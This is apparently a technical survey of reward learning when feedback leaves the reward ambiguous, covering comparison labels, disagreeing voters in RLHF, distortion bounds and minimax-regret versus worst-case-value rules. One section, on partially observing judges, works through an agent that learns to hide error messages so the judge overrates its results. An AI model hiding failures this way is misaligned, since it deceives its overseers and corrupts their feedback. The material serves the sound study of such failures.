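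Coverage of whole runs is sufficient, but it can be far harder to obtain than per-step coverage. If the logged actions are random choices between two options at each of 20 steps, the per-step coefficient is 2, but any particular run makes up only about one millionth of the logs. C_r² is then about a million if a run's reward can be anything, but only 10 if the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each step, because runs that share some steps with the target are also informative. Assumptions about the form of the reward can therefore matter far more than the number of labels.

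A similar gap can appear between groups of outcomes. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that two items can be meaningfully compared only if other comparisons connect them. If a judge compares answers about code only with each other, the labels don't determine how any of them ranks against an answer on another subject. This matters only when an agent has to choose between the two.

The way to break such ties is to show the judge different runs. In the two-step example, comparing "a, then a" with "a, then b" would identify the reward. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues propose simulating new runs in a model learned from the logs and asking the judge about those, so the agent needn't try them in the real environment.

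Asking the judge a different question can also help. Zhan and colleagues consider a judge who compares two actions in the same state by the total reward each would bring if the agent acted optimally afterwards. If the comparisons cover all actions in the states that the optimal policy visits, and the best action usually beats the others by a clear margin, the agent needs no pessimism and can take the action with the highest estimated advantage.

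### Labels that carry more information

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows a judge four labels when comparing two runs: better, worse, equally good and incomparable. Two runs are incomparable when each is better on a different objective, such as speed and safety. The paper extends the Bradley–Terry model so that a larger difference in the sum of the objectives makes a clear preference more likely, and a larger spread between the objectives makes "incomparable" more likely.

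With sufficiently varied comparisons, unlimited labels identify the sum of the objectives up to a constant, but they don't fully identify the objectives themselves. Suppose one drive beats another by 3 on speed and loses by 1 on safety. If we swapped the two objectives in every run, the judge would give the same labels. The labels also don't determine the size of the conflict, so the differences could be 2 and 0 instead of 3 and −1. With three or more objectives, infinitely many other combinations also fit.

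None of this affects an agent that maximises the sum, and Drago and colleagues prove that its optimal policies are always the same. But suppose the owner wants safety to count for 80% and speed for 20%. The faster drive is then worse by 0.2 if it scores 3 higher on speed and 1 lower on safety, but better by 0.4 if it scores 2 higher on speed and the same on safety. More labels of the same kind won't show which pair of differences is right.

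Absolute labels can also help when rewards vary around a mean, with a different spread for each option. In that case, comparisons alone can't fix the zero point or the common scale of the means and spreads. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two yes-or-no questions about each option, whether it exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1 and an option passes them 90% and 40% of the time, a normal distribution must have a mean of about 0.84 and a spread of about 0.65.

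This also sets the fixed zero that maximin value requires, provided the thresholds mean the same thing for every option. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues produced these labels with existing reward models and language models acting as judges, so any errors in those models would carry over to the labels.

A judge's response time can also indicate how much two options differ. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 31,854 trials of a perceptual comparison task, in which people took 2.2 seconds on average to judge ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the choice. If preferences work the same way, a judge who never makes a mistake could still reveal whether B is closer to A or to C by taking longer over the closer pair.

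## Comparisons from judges who disagree or see only part

The previous section assumed a single judge who could see each run in full. Developers who train language models rarely have such a judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect comparisons from many people, fit one reward to all the comparisons, and train the model to produce answers that score highly. These people disagree, often see only part of what the model did, and may overlook things that matter.

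### Equal votes with unequal stakes

Suppose users vote between two answers, A and B. Each user follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 4.6, so a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the higher-valued one 99% of the time.

| Users | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of voting for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% who care a lot | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 80% who care a little | 0 | 0.109 | 37.7% |
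| Average | 0.200 | 0.087 | 50% |

The votes split evenly, although A is worth more than twice as much as B on average. In a second population with the two answers swapped, the votes also split evenly, but B is better on average. If each person votes once, a million votes look the same in both populations.

Tossing a coin loses 0.056 on average in either population, and if these are the only two possibilities, no agent can guarantee a lower regret. The coin toss is optimal under both maximin value and minimax regret, so the loss here comes entirely from ambiguity, not pessimism. The loss grows with more answers. With 100 answers, for example, 20% of users might love one while the rest slightly prefer the other 99. Every pair still splits evenly, so the agent can only guess which answer the 20% love, and it loses 0.11.

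The votes are misleading because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The users who love A care roughly nine times as much as the others, but their chance of voting for their favourite is only four times as far from 50%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already described a more general version of this problem. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly and harms the students who need the grant.

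Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer wins against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. But they also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

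### The least that any method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large the loss can be as a ratio instead of a difference. For a given population, they divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations in which each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 would mean that unlimited comparisons always lead to the best result. A distortion above 1 means that, for some populations, the method has a loss that more comparisons cannot remove.

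If each person votes once and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves exactly this. Its solution is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in more than half of the votes. The proof bounds the Bradley–Terry curve with straight lines. If a user values two answers at u and v, the chance that they vote for the first exceeds 1/2 by at most β(u/4 − ℓv), where 1/4 is the slope of the curve at 0 and ℓ is its average slope up to the largest possible gap. NLHF's mixture wins at least half of its votes against the best mixture, so averaging the bound over users shows that the best mixture is worth at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(β) times as much as NLHF's.

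The table compares this limit with the range that the paper's bounds allow for RLHF.

| β | Chance of preferring an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Best possible distortion (NLHF) | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

As with a single judge, more reliable voters reveal less about how much they care, so the guarantee gets worse. Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 "quite reasonable" for a worst case. The ratio also makes some small losses look large. It is closest to 2.34 in populations where hardly anyone cares. If 2.3% of users value A at 1 and the rest value the alternatives at 0.01, the ratio is 2.34 but the loss is only 0.013.

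RLHF can do far worse when developers limit how far training may move the model from its original answers, as they usually do. Suppose β is 10 and 0.045% of users value answer b at 1 and everything else at 0. All the others value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all the votes involve c, but the original model almost never produces c, and the limit prevents it from learning to. Against c, b wins 0.050% of votes and a wins 0.035%, so RLHF scores b above a and trains the model to give b. Giving a would produce about 220 times the average utility. With β = 4.6, the same construction gives a ratio of only 2.2. In general, RLHF's distortion under such a limit can grow exponentially with β, while NLHF's stays at D(β). Much of RLHF's loss therefore comes from the method and not from the data.

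### Several votes, groups and ratings

Asking each user to vote more than once can help, because it shows how consistent individuals are. In the example with A and B, suppose each user votes on the same pair several times, independently. Two votes each aren't enough, since 31% of users choose A twice and 31% choose B twice in both populations. With three votes each, 23.7% of the first population always choose A and 19.3% always choose B. These figures are reversed in the second population, so the learner can tell the two apart.

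However, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of votes per person, some pairs of populations produce identical votes but rank the two options in opposite orders. The possible error shrinks as each person votes more times. With β = 4.6, the better option's advantage in such populations can be about 0.20 with one or two votes per person, and 0.085 with three or four. The calculation assumes independent votes, but people may remember their previous answer and repeat it.

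Gölz and colleagues show that even with the extra votes, the limit D(β) still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every alternative by majority vote, including RLHF and NLHF. To do better, a method must sometimes choose an answer that most people reject, as the admissions chatbot should when it mentions the Pell Grant.

Another approach is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume that a user's account settings or history reveal which of several overlapping groups the user belongs to. Their algorithm needs only one vote per user and achieves the limit D(β) for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the A and B example, an agent that knew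 which users loved A could give everyone their favourite and achieve an average of 0.287, better than giving everyone A. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the limit is again D(β).

Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated vote per person and measured the results on held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

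Ratings of how much people like each answer could remove the ambiguity. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward fitted to numerical utilities by least squares converges to average utility even with hidden context. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always choose the most preferred model, and argues for collecting such ratings.

People use rating scales differently, though. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies users who agree on the ranking of n items but have different, unknown thresholds for a good rating. The learner has to ask each new user questions to learn their threshold before that user's ratings become useful. Roughly n log n ratings are enough to place each item within a constant distance of its true rank, but greater precision takes many more. Ratings are also reliable only if people rate honestly.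 If the 80% who slightly prefer B all rated it 1, its average would rise from 0.087 to 0.8, and the learner would choose B.

### Caution about disagreement

A learner can also try to detect disagreement and avoid answers that cause it. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the learner which was which. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their estimated values cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

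This form of caution worked because the controversial answers were harmful. It might not work for the Pell Grant. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 1 more than silence to 20% of users and 0.1 less to the others. If we set the value of silence to 0 for everyone, the lowest value of mentioning the grant is −0.1, so a cautious chatbot says nothing. If we instead set the value of mentioning it to 0 for everyone, the lowest value of silence is −1, so the chatbot mentions the grant. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so maximin again depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

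### Judges who see only part of a run

Even comparisons from a single judge with a fixed reward can leave that reward permanently ambiguous if the judge sees only part of the run. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that the judge forms a belief about what happened and compares expected rewards under that belief.

Suppose an agent can try to install a program. Success is worth 1, failure −1 and not trying 0. Attempts succeed 40% of the time. The agent can hide error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves an empty log, just as not trying does. The judge thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of being a hidden failure, and so values the log at −0.1.

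| Action | True value | Value according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Don't try | 0 | −0.10 |
| Try with errors visible | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| Try with errors hidden | −0.2 | 0.34 |

A learner that takes the comparisons at face value will train the agent to hide errors, at a loss of 0.2 per run, however many comparisons it gets. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gets a better score by making the judge overestimate its results. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, for example by producing long logs that the judge doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, any suboptimal policy this training produces must show at least one of these problems relative to any optimal policy that the training rejects.

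A learner that knows the judge's beliefs can sometimes correct for them. If a hidden failure is exactly as bad as a visible one, the learner can work backwards from the −0.1 and find that not trying is worth 0. But hiding the errors might itself matter. The comparisons then establish only that

0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.9 × (value of not trying) = −0.1.

The true values, −1 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and −1, which would strongly favor hiding failures. The lever example had the same problem, because demonstrations revealed only the average payoff of two states. Lang and colleagues show that this is the only ambiguity left once the learner knows the judge's beliefs. Two reward functions remain indistinguishable exactly when, up to a constant, the difference between their totals averages to 0 under the judge's belief for every possible observation.

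In four small simulations, an uncorrected learner never found the optimal policy, while a learner with the correct model of the judge found it in three. The theory guaranteed only two of these successes. In the third, other reward functions still fitted the comparisons, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. Lang and colleagues also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned totals.

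Because nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible run of a complex system, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the judge's beliefs in terms of a few features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features. If a judge always assumes that fast runs are also careless, for example, the learner can't tell from the judge's feedback how much speed and care each matter. The learner doesn't need the judge's exact features, as long as its own model can represent every reward and judgment that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but they haven't tested this.

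### Differences that judges overlook

People can also miss something that is in plain view, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models this by letting the log-odds of preferring answer i to answer j be

η_ij + β_ij(r_i − r_j).

Here r_i and r_j are the rewards the judge would assign after careful thought, β_ij measures how closely the judge attends to the difference, and η_ij is a default tendency, such as preferring the longer answer. An even split of votes may mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better but the judges missed the difference.

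If attention and defaults can vary freely between pairs, comparisons rule out no rewards, because for any rewards we can choose defaults that reproduce the observed votes. Without defaults, any rewards that order each compared pair as the majority does will still fit. The votes are then no more informative than a noiseless judge's ranking, which can't determine whether to take a gamble.

Uneven attention can also make the standard method rank options wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Judges choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C raises B's score. An agent that followed the model would lose 1 on every choice between A and B, while one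 that followed the majority would lose nothing.

If votes follow a single Bradley–Terry reward, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, must add up to 0. Votes from judges who disagree or see only part of what they compare can break this rule. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* tests it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, which no reward can explain, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each model. The result also doesn't show that inattention was the cause, because pooling votes from people who disagree can produce cycles too.

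*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed reward model doesn't solve this. A model that can distinguish more answers loses less information from treating different answers as the same, but it also has to account for more cycles. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the smallest total error.

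If judges pay some attention and the learner knows how much, more votes eventually reveal which answer is better. But the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about 100 times as many votes. Measuring how people choose can provide information that the votes lack. The response times in the previous section came from 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on people's choices varied sixfold between participants, so the same percentage of correct votes could reflect differences of very different sizes.

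The researchers who collected these data also tracked where people looked. An extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 rise in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step improvement in its angle. A learner could use gaze to estimate default tendencies, although people may also look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it. Response times could help distinguish a close call from a large difference that people struggled to judge. They may be less useful when judges miss a flaw completely, since they then have no reason to hesitate.

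## Computing the remaining loss, and choosing between worst-case and average rules

Demonstrations and comparisons can both leave a loss that more data of the same kind won't remove. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (Lazzati and Metelli, ICLR 2026) shows how to calculate that loss from the feedback without knowing the true reward.

### What the reward is for

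In their framework, a reward-learning problem consists of feedback, which determines the feasible set, and an application, which is the intended use of the reward. An application has a set of possible answers x and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad answer x is if r is the true reward. When the application is planning, the answers are policies and the loss is regret. When it is estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, the answers are numbers and the loss is the estimation error.

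The uninformativeness of the feedback is the smallest worst-case loss that any answer can guarantee:

I = min over x of (max over feasible r of L(r, x)).

If the loss is regret, I is the cost of ambiguity defined in the first section. The value of I depends on the application, so the same feedback can be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

Skalse and colleagues ask only whether every feasible reward gives the same answer. The size of the loss can be more useful. Suppose two rewards remain. Under the first, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. Under the second, A is worth 0.95 and B is worth 1. The best option differs, so the ambiguity counts as harmful, but an agent that always picks A loses at most 0.05. It can lower its worst-case regret very slightly, to 0.048, by picking B 4.8% of the time. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the two equally, but that would lose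 0.5 under the first reward.)

### One bound for both kinds of uncertainty

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the difference in value between two policies. It accepts demonstrations from experts who fall at most t short of optimal, comparisons between two runs, and comparisons between two policies. In a policy comparison, a judge might watch two people drive many times and say who drives better.

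A policy's value is the sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each comparison is therefore a linear constraint on the reward, and each demonstration is a convex one. The algorithm can then use standard convex optimisation to find the largest feasible difference, M, and the smallest, m. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and I is half the width of the range, (M − m)/2.

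With limited data, Rob-ReL has to estimate those weights from recorded runs. It also has to learn the dynamics wherever an expert gave demonstrations, because the feasible set depends on them. Theorem 5.3 states that, with high probability,

error in the estimate ≤ I + ε.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about S·A·H⁵/(ε²ξ²) recorded runs of each policy and up to S²·A·H⁵/(ε²ξ²) exploratory runs in each environment with demonstrations. S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. ξ measures how much room the constraints leave. The algorithm's estimate of I is also within ε of the true value, so the user can see how much loss to expect.

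Uncertainty about the dynamics and the demonstrated policies goes into ε, which halves when the number of runs quadruples. Ambiguity about the reward goes into I, which doesn't depend on the number of runs and can be reduced only by feedback that adds a new constraint. Villin and colleagues' bound for new environments also has a term that more data can't shrink, but that term is only an upper limit, whereas no method can guarantee an error below I from the same feedback.

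Uncertainty about the dynamics is in the shrinking term because the algorithm in the theorem can explore freely. If it could not explore part of the expert's environment, some of that uncertainty could be permanent too, as it was for the route whose second stage nobody had logged.

The theorem also requires at least one reward that satisfies every constraint with a margin of ξ. This rules out treating demonstrations as exactly optimal, because no expert can do better than the best policy. The user therefore has to allow a tolerance t above 0, and ξ can't be larger than t. With a tolerance of 0.1, the factor 1/ξ² is at least 100, and with 0.01 it is at least 10,000. A larger tolerance reduces the data needed but lets more rewards satisfy the constraints, which can increase I.

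A tolerance that is too strict may exclude the true reward, and then the calculated error bound no longer holds. Kim and colleagues' declared limits carry the same risk.

### Six pieces of feedback about a road

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a three-lane road on which each position holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. A person called Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. Over five steps, a policy that always steers right is worth 0.39 more to her than one that always steers left.

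The learner's only information about Alice's values is one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three run comparisons, all consistent with those values. The rewards that fit this feedback give differences between the policies' values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which has a worst-case error of 0.82 and an actual error of 0.19.

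A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward might estimate 1.02 when the truth was −0.62, an error of 1.64, or it might happen to pick a reward that gives exactly 0.39. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for estimates like this, the robust answer can at best halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary choice, as it does here.

The experiment used the exact policies and dynamics, so the 0.82 comes entirely from ambiguity about the reward. Recording more data from the same policies wouldn't reduce it.

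Now suppose the learner has to choose one of the two policies for Alice instead of estimating the difference. The same range of differences gives these results:

| Rule | Chance of steering right | Worst-case regret | Regret under Alice's true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 62% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Average, if the prior's mean difference is above 0 | 100% | 0.62 | 0 |
| Average, if the prior's mean difference is below 0 | 0% | 1.02 | 0.39 |
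| Maximin value | Any | Up to 1.02 | Up to 0.39 |

All policies tie again under maximin value, because rewards in this framework can't be negative and a reward of 0 for every item satisfies all six constraints.

Ambiguity accounts for 0.39 of the worst-case regret in this choice, and any more comes from the decision rule. Maximin value allows a regret of up to 1.02, so a different rule could avoid as much as 0.63 of that without any more feedback.

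Averaging does better than the minimax-regret rule if its prior favors the true reward. If the prior correctly describes how often each reward occurs, the averaging agent's mean regret can't exceed the minimax regret, since the agent could have used the minimax-regret policy. But its regret under one particular reward can be much larger, and the user can't detect this from the feedback.

One more question would help Alice. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the next piece of feedback by how much it would reduce I in the worst case. If she says she prefers steering right, the difference must lie between 0 and 1.02. That settles the choice, so the loss from ambiguity in choosing falls to 0, but the estimate of how much she prefers steering right could still be wrong by up to 0.51.

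### Answers that no feasible reward recommends

Picking a feasible reward and planning with it can also rule out the safest policy. Suppose two rewards remain. Option A is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, option B is worth 0 and 1, and option C is worth 0.7 under both. C isn't the best option under either reward, so an agent that plans with just one of the rewards picks A or B and risks losing 1. The minimax-regret agent picks C and loses at most 0.3.

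Lazzati and Metelli show that, for this reason, a learner that must output a single reward may do best to choose one outside the feasible set. Here, a reward that made C the best option would lead to the right plan, even though the feedback has ruled it out as a description of what the person wants.

### The case against worst-case rules

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend averaging rather than a worst-case rule for an agent that must act in a new environment after seeing an expert in an old one. They describe picking any feasible reward as too optimistic and worst-case rules as potentially "overly conservative".

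They criticise minimax regret, which they proposed in their earlier work, rather than maximin value. "Conservative" is a slightly odd description of minimax regret, because the rule guards against missing something good as well as against choosing something bad. That is why the robot in the earlier example crossed the unknown terrain 60% of the time. Their other objections are more specific.

Worst-case regret can be infinite. If an expert is optimal under some reward, the expert is also optimal under that reward multiplied by any positive number, so all of these scaled rewards are feasible. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 makes every regret 1,000 times larger, and the multiplier has no upper limit. Unless some policy is optimal under every feasible reward, all policies then have infinite worst-case regret, and a worst-case rule can't choose between them. For experts who act partly at random,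 unlimited potential shaping can have the same effect once the dynamics change.

The usual remedy is to assume that every reward lies between −1 and 1. But Lazzati and Metelli point out that nobody knows what bias this range introduces compared with another. For example, the limits on the unknown terrain's value strongly affected how often the minimax-regret robot crossed it.

Averaging over possible rewards also depends on the limits set for them. Without limits, a uniform prior doesn't exist, because its total weight would be infinite. Suppose a robot can cross terrain whose reward is unknown or take a detour with a reward of −0.2. If the terrain's reward is uniform between −1 and 1, its mean is 0, so an averaging robot crosses. If the limits are −10 and 1, the mean is −4.5 and the robot takes the detour.

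A policy's worst-case regret is also generally hard to compute, because an algorithm has to maximise a convex function over the feasible set. Rob-ReL avoids this because it compares only two given policies. Averaging is much easier, since it amounts to planning with the average reward.

### A uniform prior isn't neutral

Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards favours some behaviours over others. Suppose an expert can stay in one place and earn a fixed reward at every step, or move permanently to another place and choose between two other rewards there. For a very patient expert, staying is best only if the reward for staying is the highest of the three. If all rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the chance of this is 1/3. The prior therefore gives leaving a probability of 2/3, only because the second place offers two chances of a high reward.

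They propose a different prior for each environment. It is uniform over all rewards that keep two quantities within set limits: the value of the best policy from each state, and the loss from taking each action instead of the best one. Before any demonstration, every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be the one an optimal expert follows. This holds in the expert's environment but may fail in the new one.

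The equal chances also matter less than they seem to, because once the agent has seen the expert's choice in every state, it averages only over the rewards that explain those choices. Doubling the prior weight of all those rewards together wouldn't change the result. The result depends on how the prior divides its weight among them, which equal chances for every policy don't determine.

### What the average reward recommends

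With this prior, the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call a reward centroid, has a simple formula. If the expert is optimal and deterministic, the centroid assigns, up to a change of scale, 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in each state the expert visits. If the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, the centroid assigns each action the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it.

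Neither formula includes the dynamics, so the agent can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone. For a deterministic expert, a finite number of demonstrations is enough to find the centroid exactly with high probability. In the expert's own environment, a policy optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward.

A new environment is harder. Suppose an expert starts in cell 1 of a four-cell corridor, presses "right" three times and stays in cell 4, the only cell with a reward. In the new environment the buttons are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. The centroid reward for pressing "right" in cell 1 is 1, but the button now just pushes the agent against the wall. The agent can therefore collect the highest possible centroid reward forever without leaving cell 1. Its true reward is 0, and with γ = 0.9 it loses about 7.3 compared with walking to cell 4. More demonstrations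 in the old corridor wouldn't change this.

The loss comes from a prior that assigns a separate reward to pressing each button in each cell. If the agent knew that rewards depended only on the cell, every feasible reward would make walking to cell 4 optimal, because the reversal changes only which buttons to press. Both minimax regret and averaging would then get it there. Better information about the form of the reward matters more here than which of those two rules the agent uses.

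Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on 10 × 10 grids where the new environment reversed the direction buttons and, in some tests, put certain cells off limits. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions wherever the expert had been, and closely resembled policies designed to imitate the expert's overall pattern of states and actions. The simulations don't measure the method's regret or compare it with minimax regret, so they are weak evidence that averaging loses less. Lazzati and Metelli also note a 2017 finding that the logarithmic version could cause errors in new environments.

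### Value and regret in language-model training

The choice between worst-case value and worst-case regret also matters in RLHF, where training can keep raising a language model's score on the learned reward after its answers have started to get worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the two criteria as remedies for this problem.

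The uncertainty set contains every distribution of users' rewards within a given distance of the learned scores. Only the average across users affects a policy's value, so for each prompt this only requires that the errors in the learned scores, over all possible answers, sum to at most δ, a limit the designer sets.

Suppose a prompt has two answers with learned scores of 1 and 0.6, and δ is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the score of the answer the model gives more often produces the lowest value. Adding 0.5 to the score of a high-scoring answer that the model gives too rarely produces the highest regret.

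| Rule | Chance of the first answer | Lowest value | Worst-case regret | Regret if the learned scores are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Minimax regret | 90% | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Trust the learned scores | 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

Maximin value raises the lowest value slightly but allows much higher worst-case regret. An agent that averages over a prior centred on the learned scores behaves like the one in the last row, and in this example its worst-case regret is close to the minimum.

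If δ is below 0.4, the errors can't reverse the ranking, and all three rules always give the first answer. Once δ passes 0.4, maximin value jumps to an even split, while minimax regret shifts gradually. Minimax regret also approaches an even split when δ is very large, so it can lose a lot of reward if the designer greatly overestimates the possible error.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank all the answers correctly, minimax regret earns at least as much true reward as maximin value, whatever the budget. This supports choosing minimax regret over maximin value, but it doesn't support hedging over trusting the scores. When the ranking is correct, hedging can only reduce reward compared with always giving the top answer.

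### How the two kinds of caution performed

Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a learned reward that agreed with a separate, larger reward model on 85.7% of pairs. They used the larger model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The table shows each method's greatest improvement during training, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training methods that use the learned reward without correcting for possible errors in it.

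| Method | Greatest improvement in quality score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, soft version with a growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, hard version | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The regret methods add a bonus to answers with a high learned score that the model rarely gives. The hard version gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, while the soft version spreads it over several. The growing budget allows for larger errors as the model moves further from its starting point, because the learned reward is likely to become less reliable.

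Worst-case value did much worse than using no caution. Worst-case regret did better in both versions, but only the soft version with a growing budget beat the standard methods, so the details of the method mattered as well as the decision rule.

To get these scores, a developer would also have to stop training at the best moment, and finding that moment would require a reliable measure of true quality. Wang and colleagues' procedure uses a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune other settings. A developer with such a model could also use it to improve the learned reward directly. And since the final scores came from a model, the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the answers.

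### When the budget can shrink

Wang and colleagues also bound the regret of both rules among policies that stay close to the starting model. Let ε be the average error in the learned reward, with each answer weighted by how often it appears in the comparison data. If the true reward is within that error, regret is at most

2ε × a coverage coefficient

for either rule. For maximin value, the coefficient is large if the best policy often gives answers that are rare in the data. For minimax regret, it depends on how differently the best policy and its plausible rivals use those rare answers. The second coefficient is small if the rivals are similar to the best policy, but it can also be the larger of the two, so the bounds don't show that minimax regret always loses less.

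Both bounds fall to 0 if ε does. With one consistent judge and varied enough comparisons, more labels can reduce the error. A designer who reduces the budget to match will eventually lose nothing from either kind of caution. In the two-answer example, this happens once δ falls below 0.4.

If the labels come from people with unequal stakes, the learned scores may never converge to average utility, so collecting more votes does not justify reducing the budget δ. If δ stays at 0.5 and the learned scores happen to be right, maximin value loses 0.20 on every such prompt and minimax regret loses 0.04, however many people vote.
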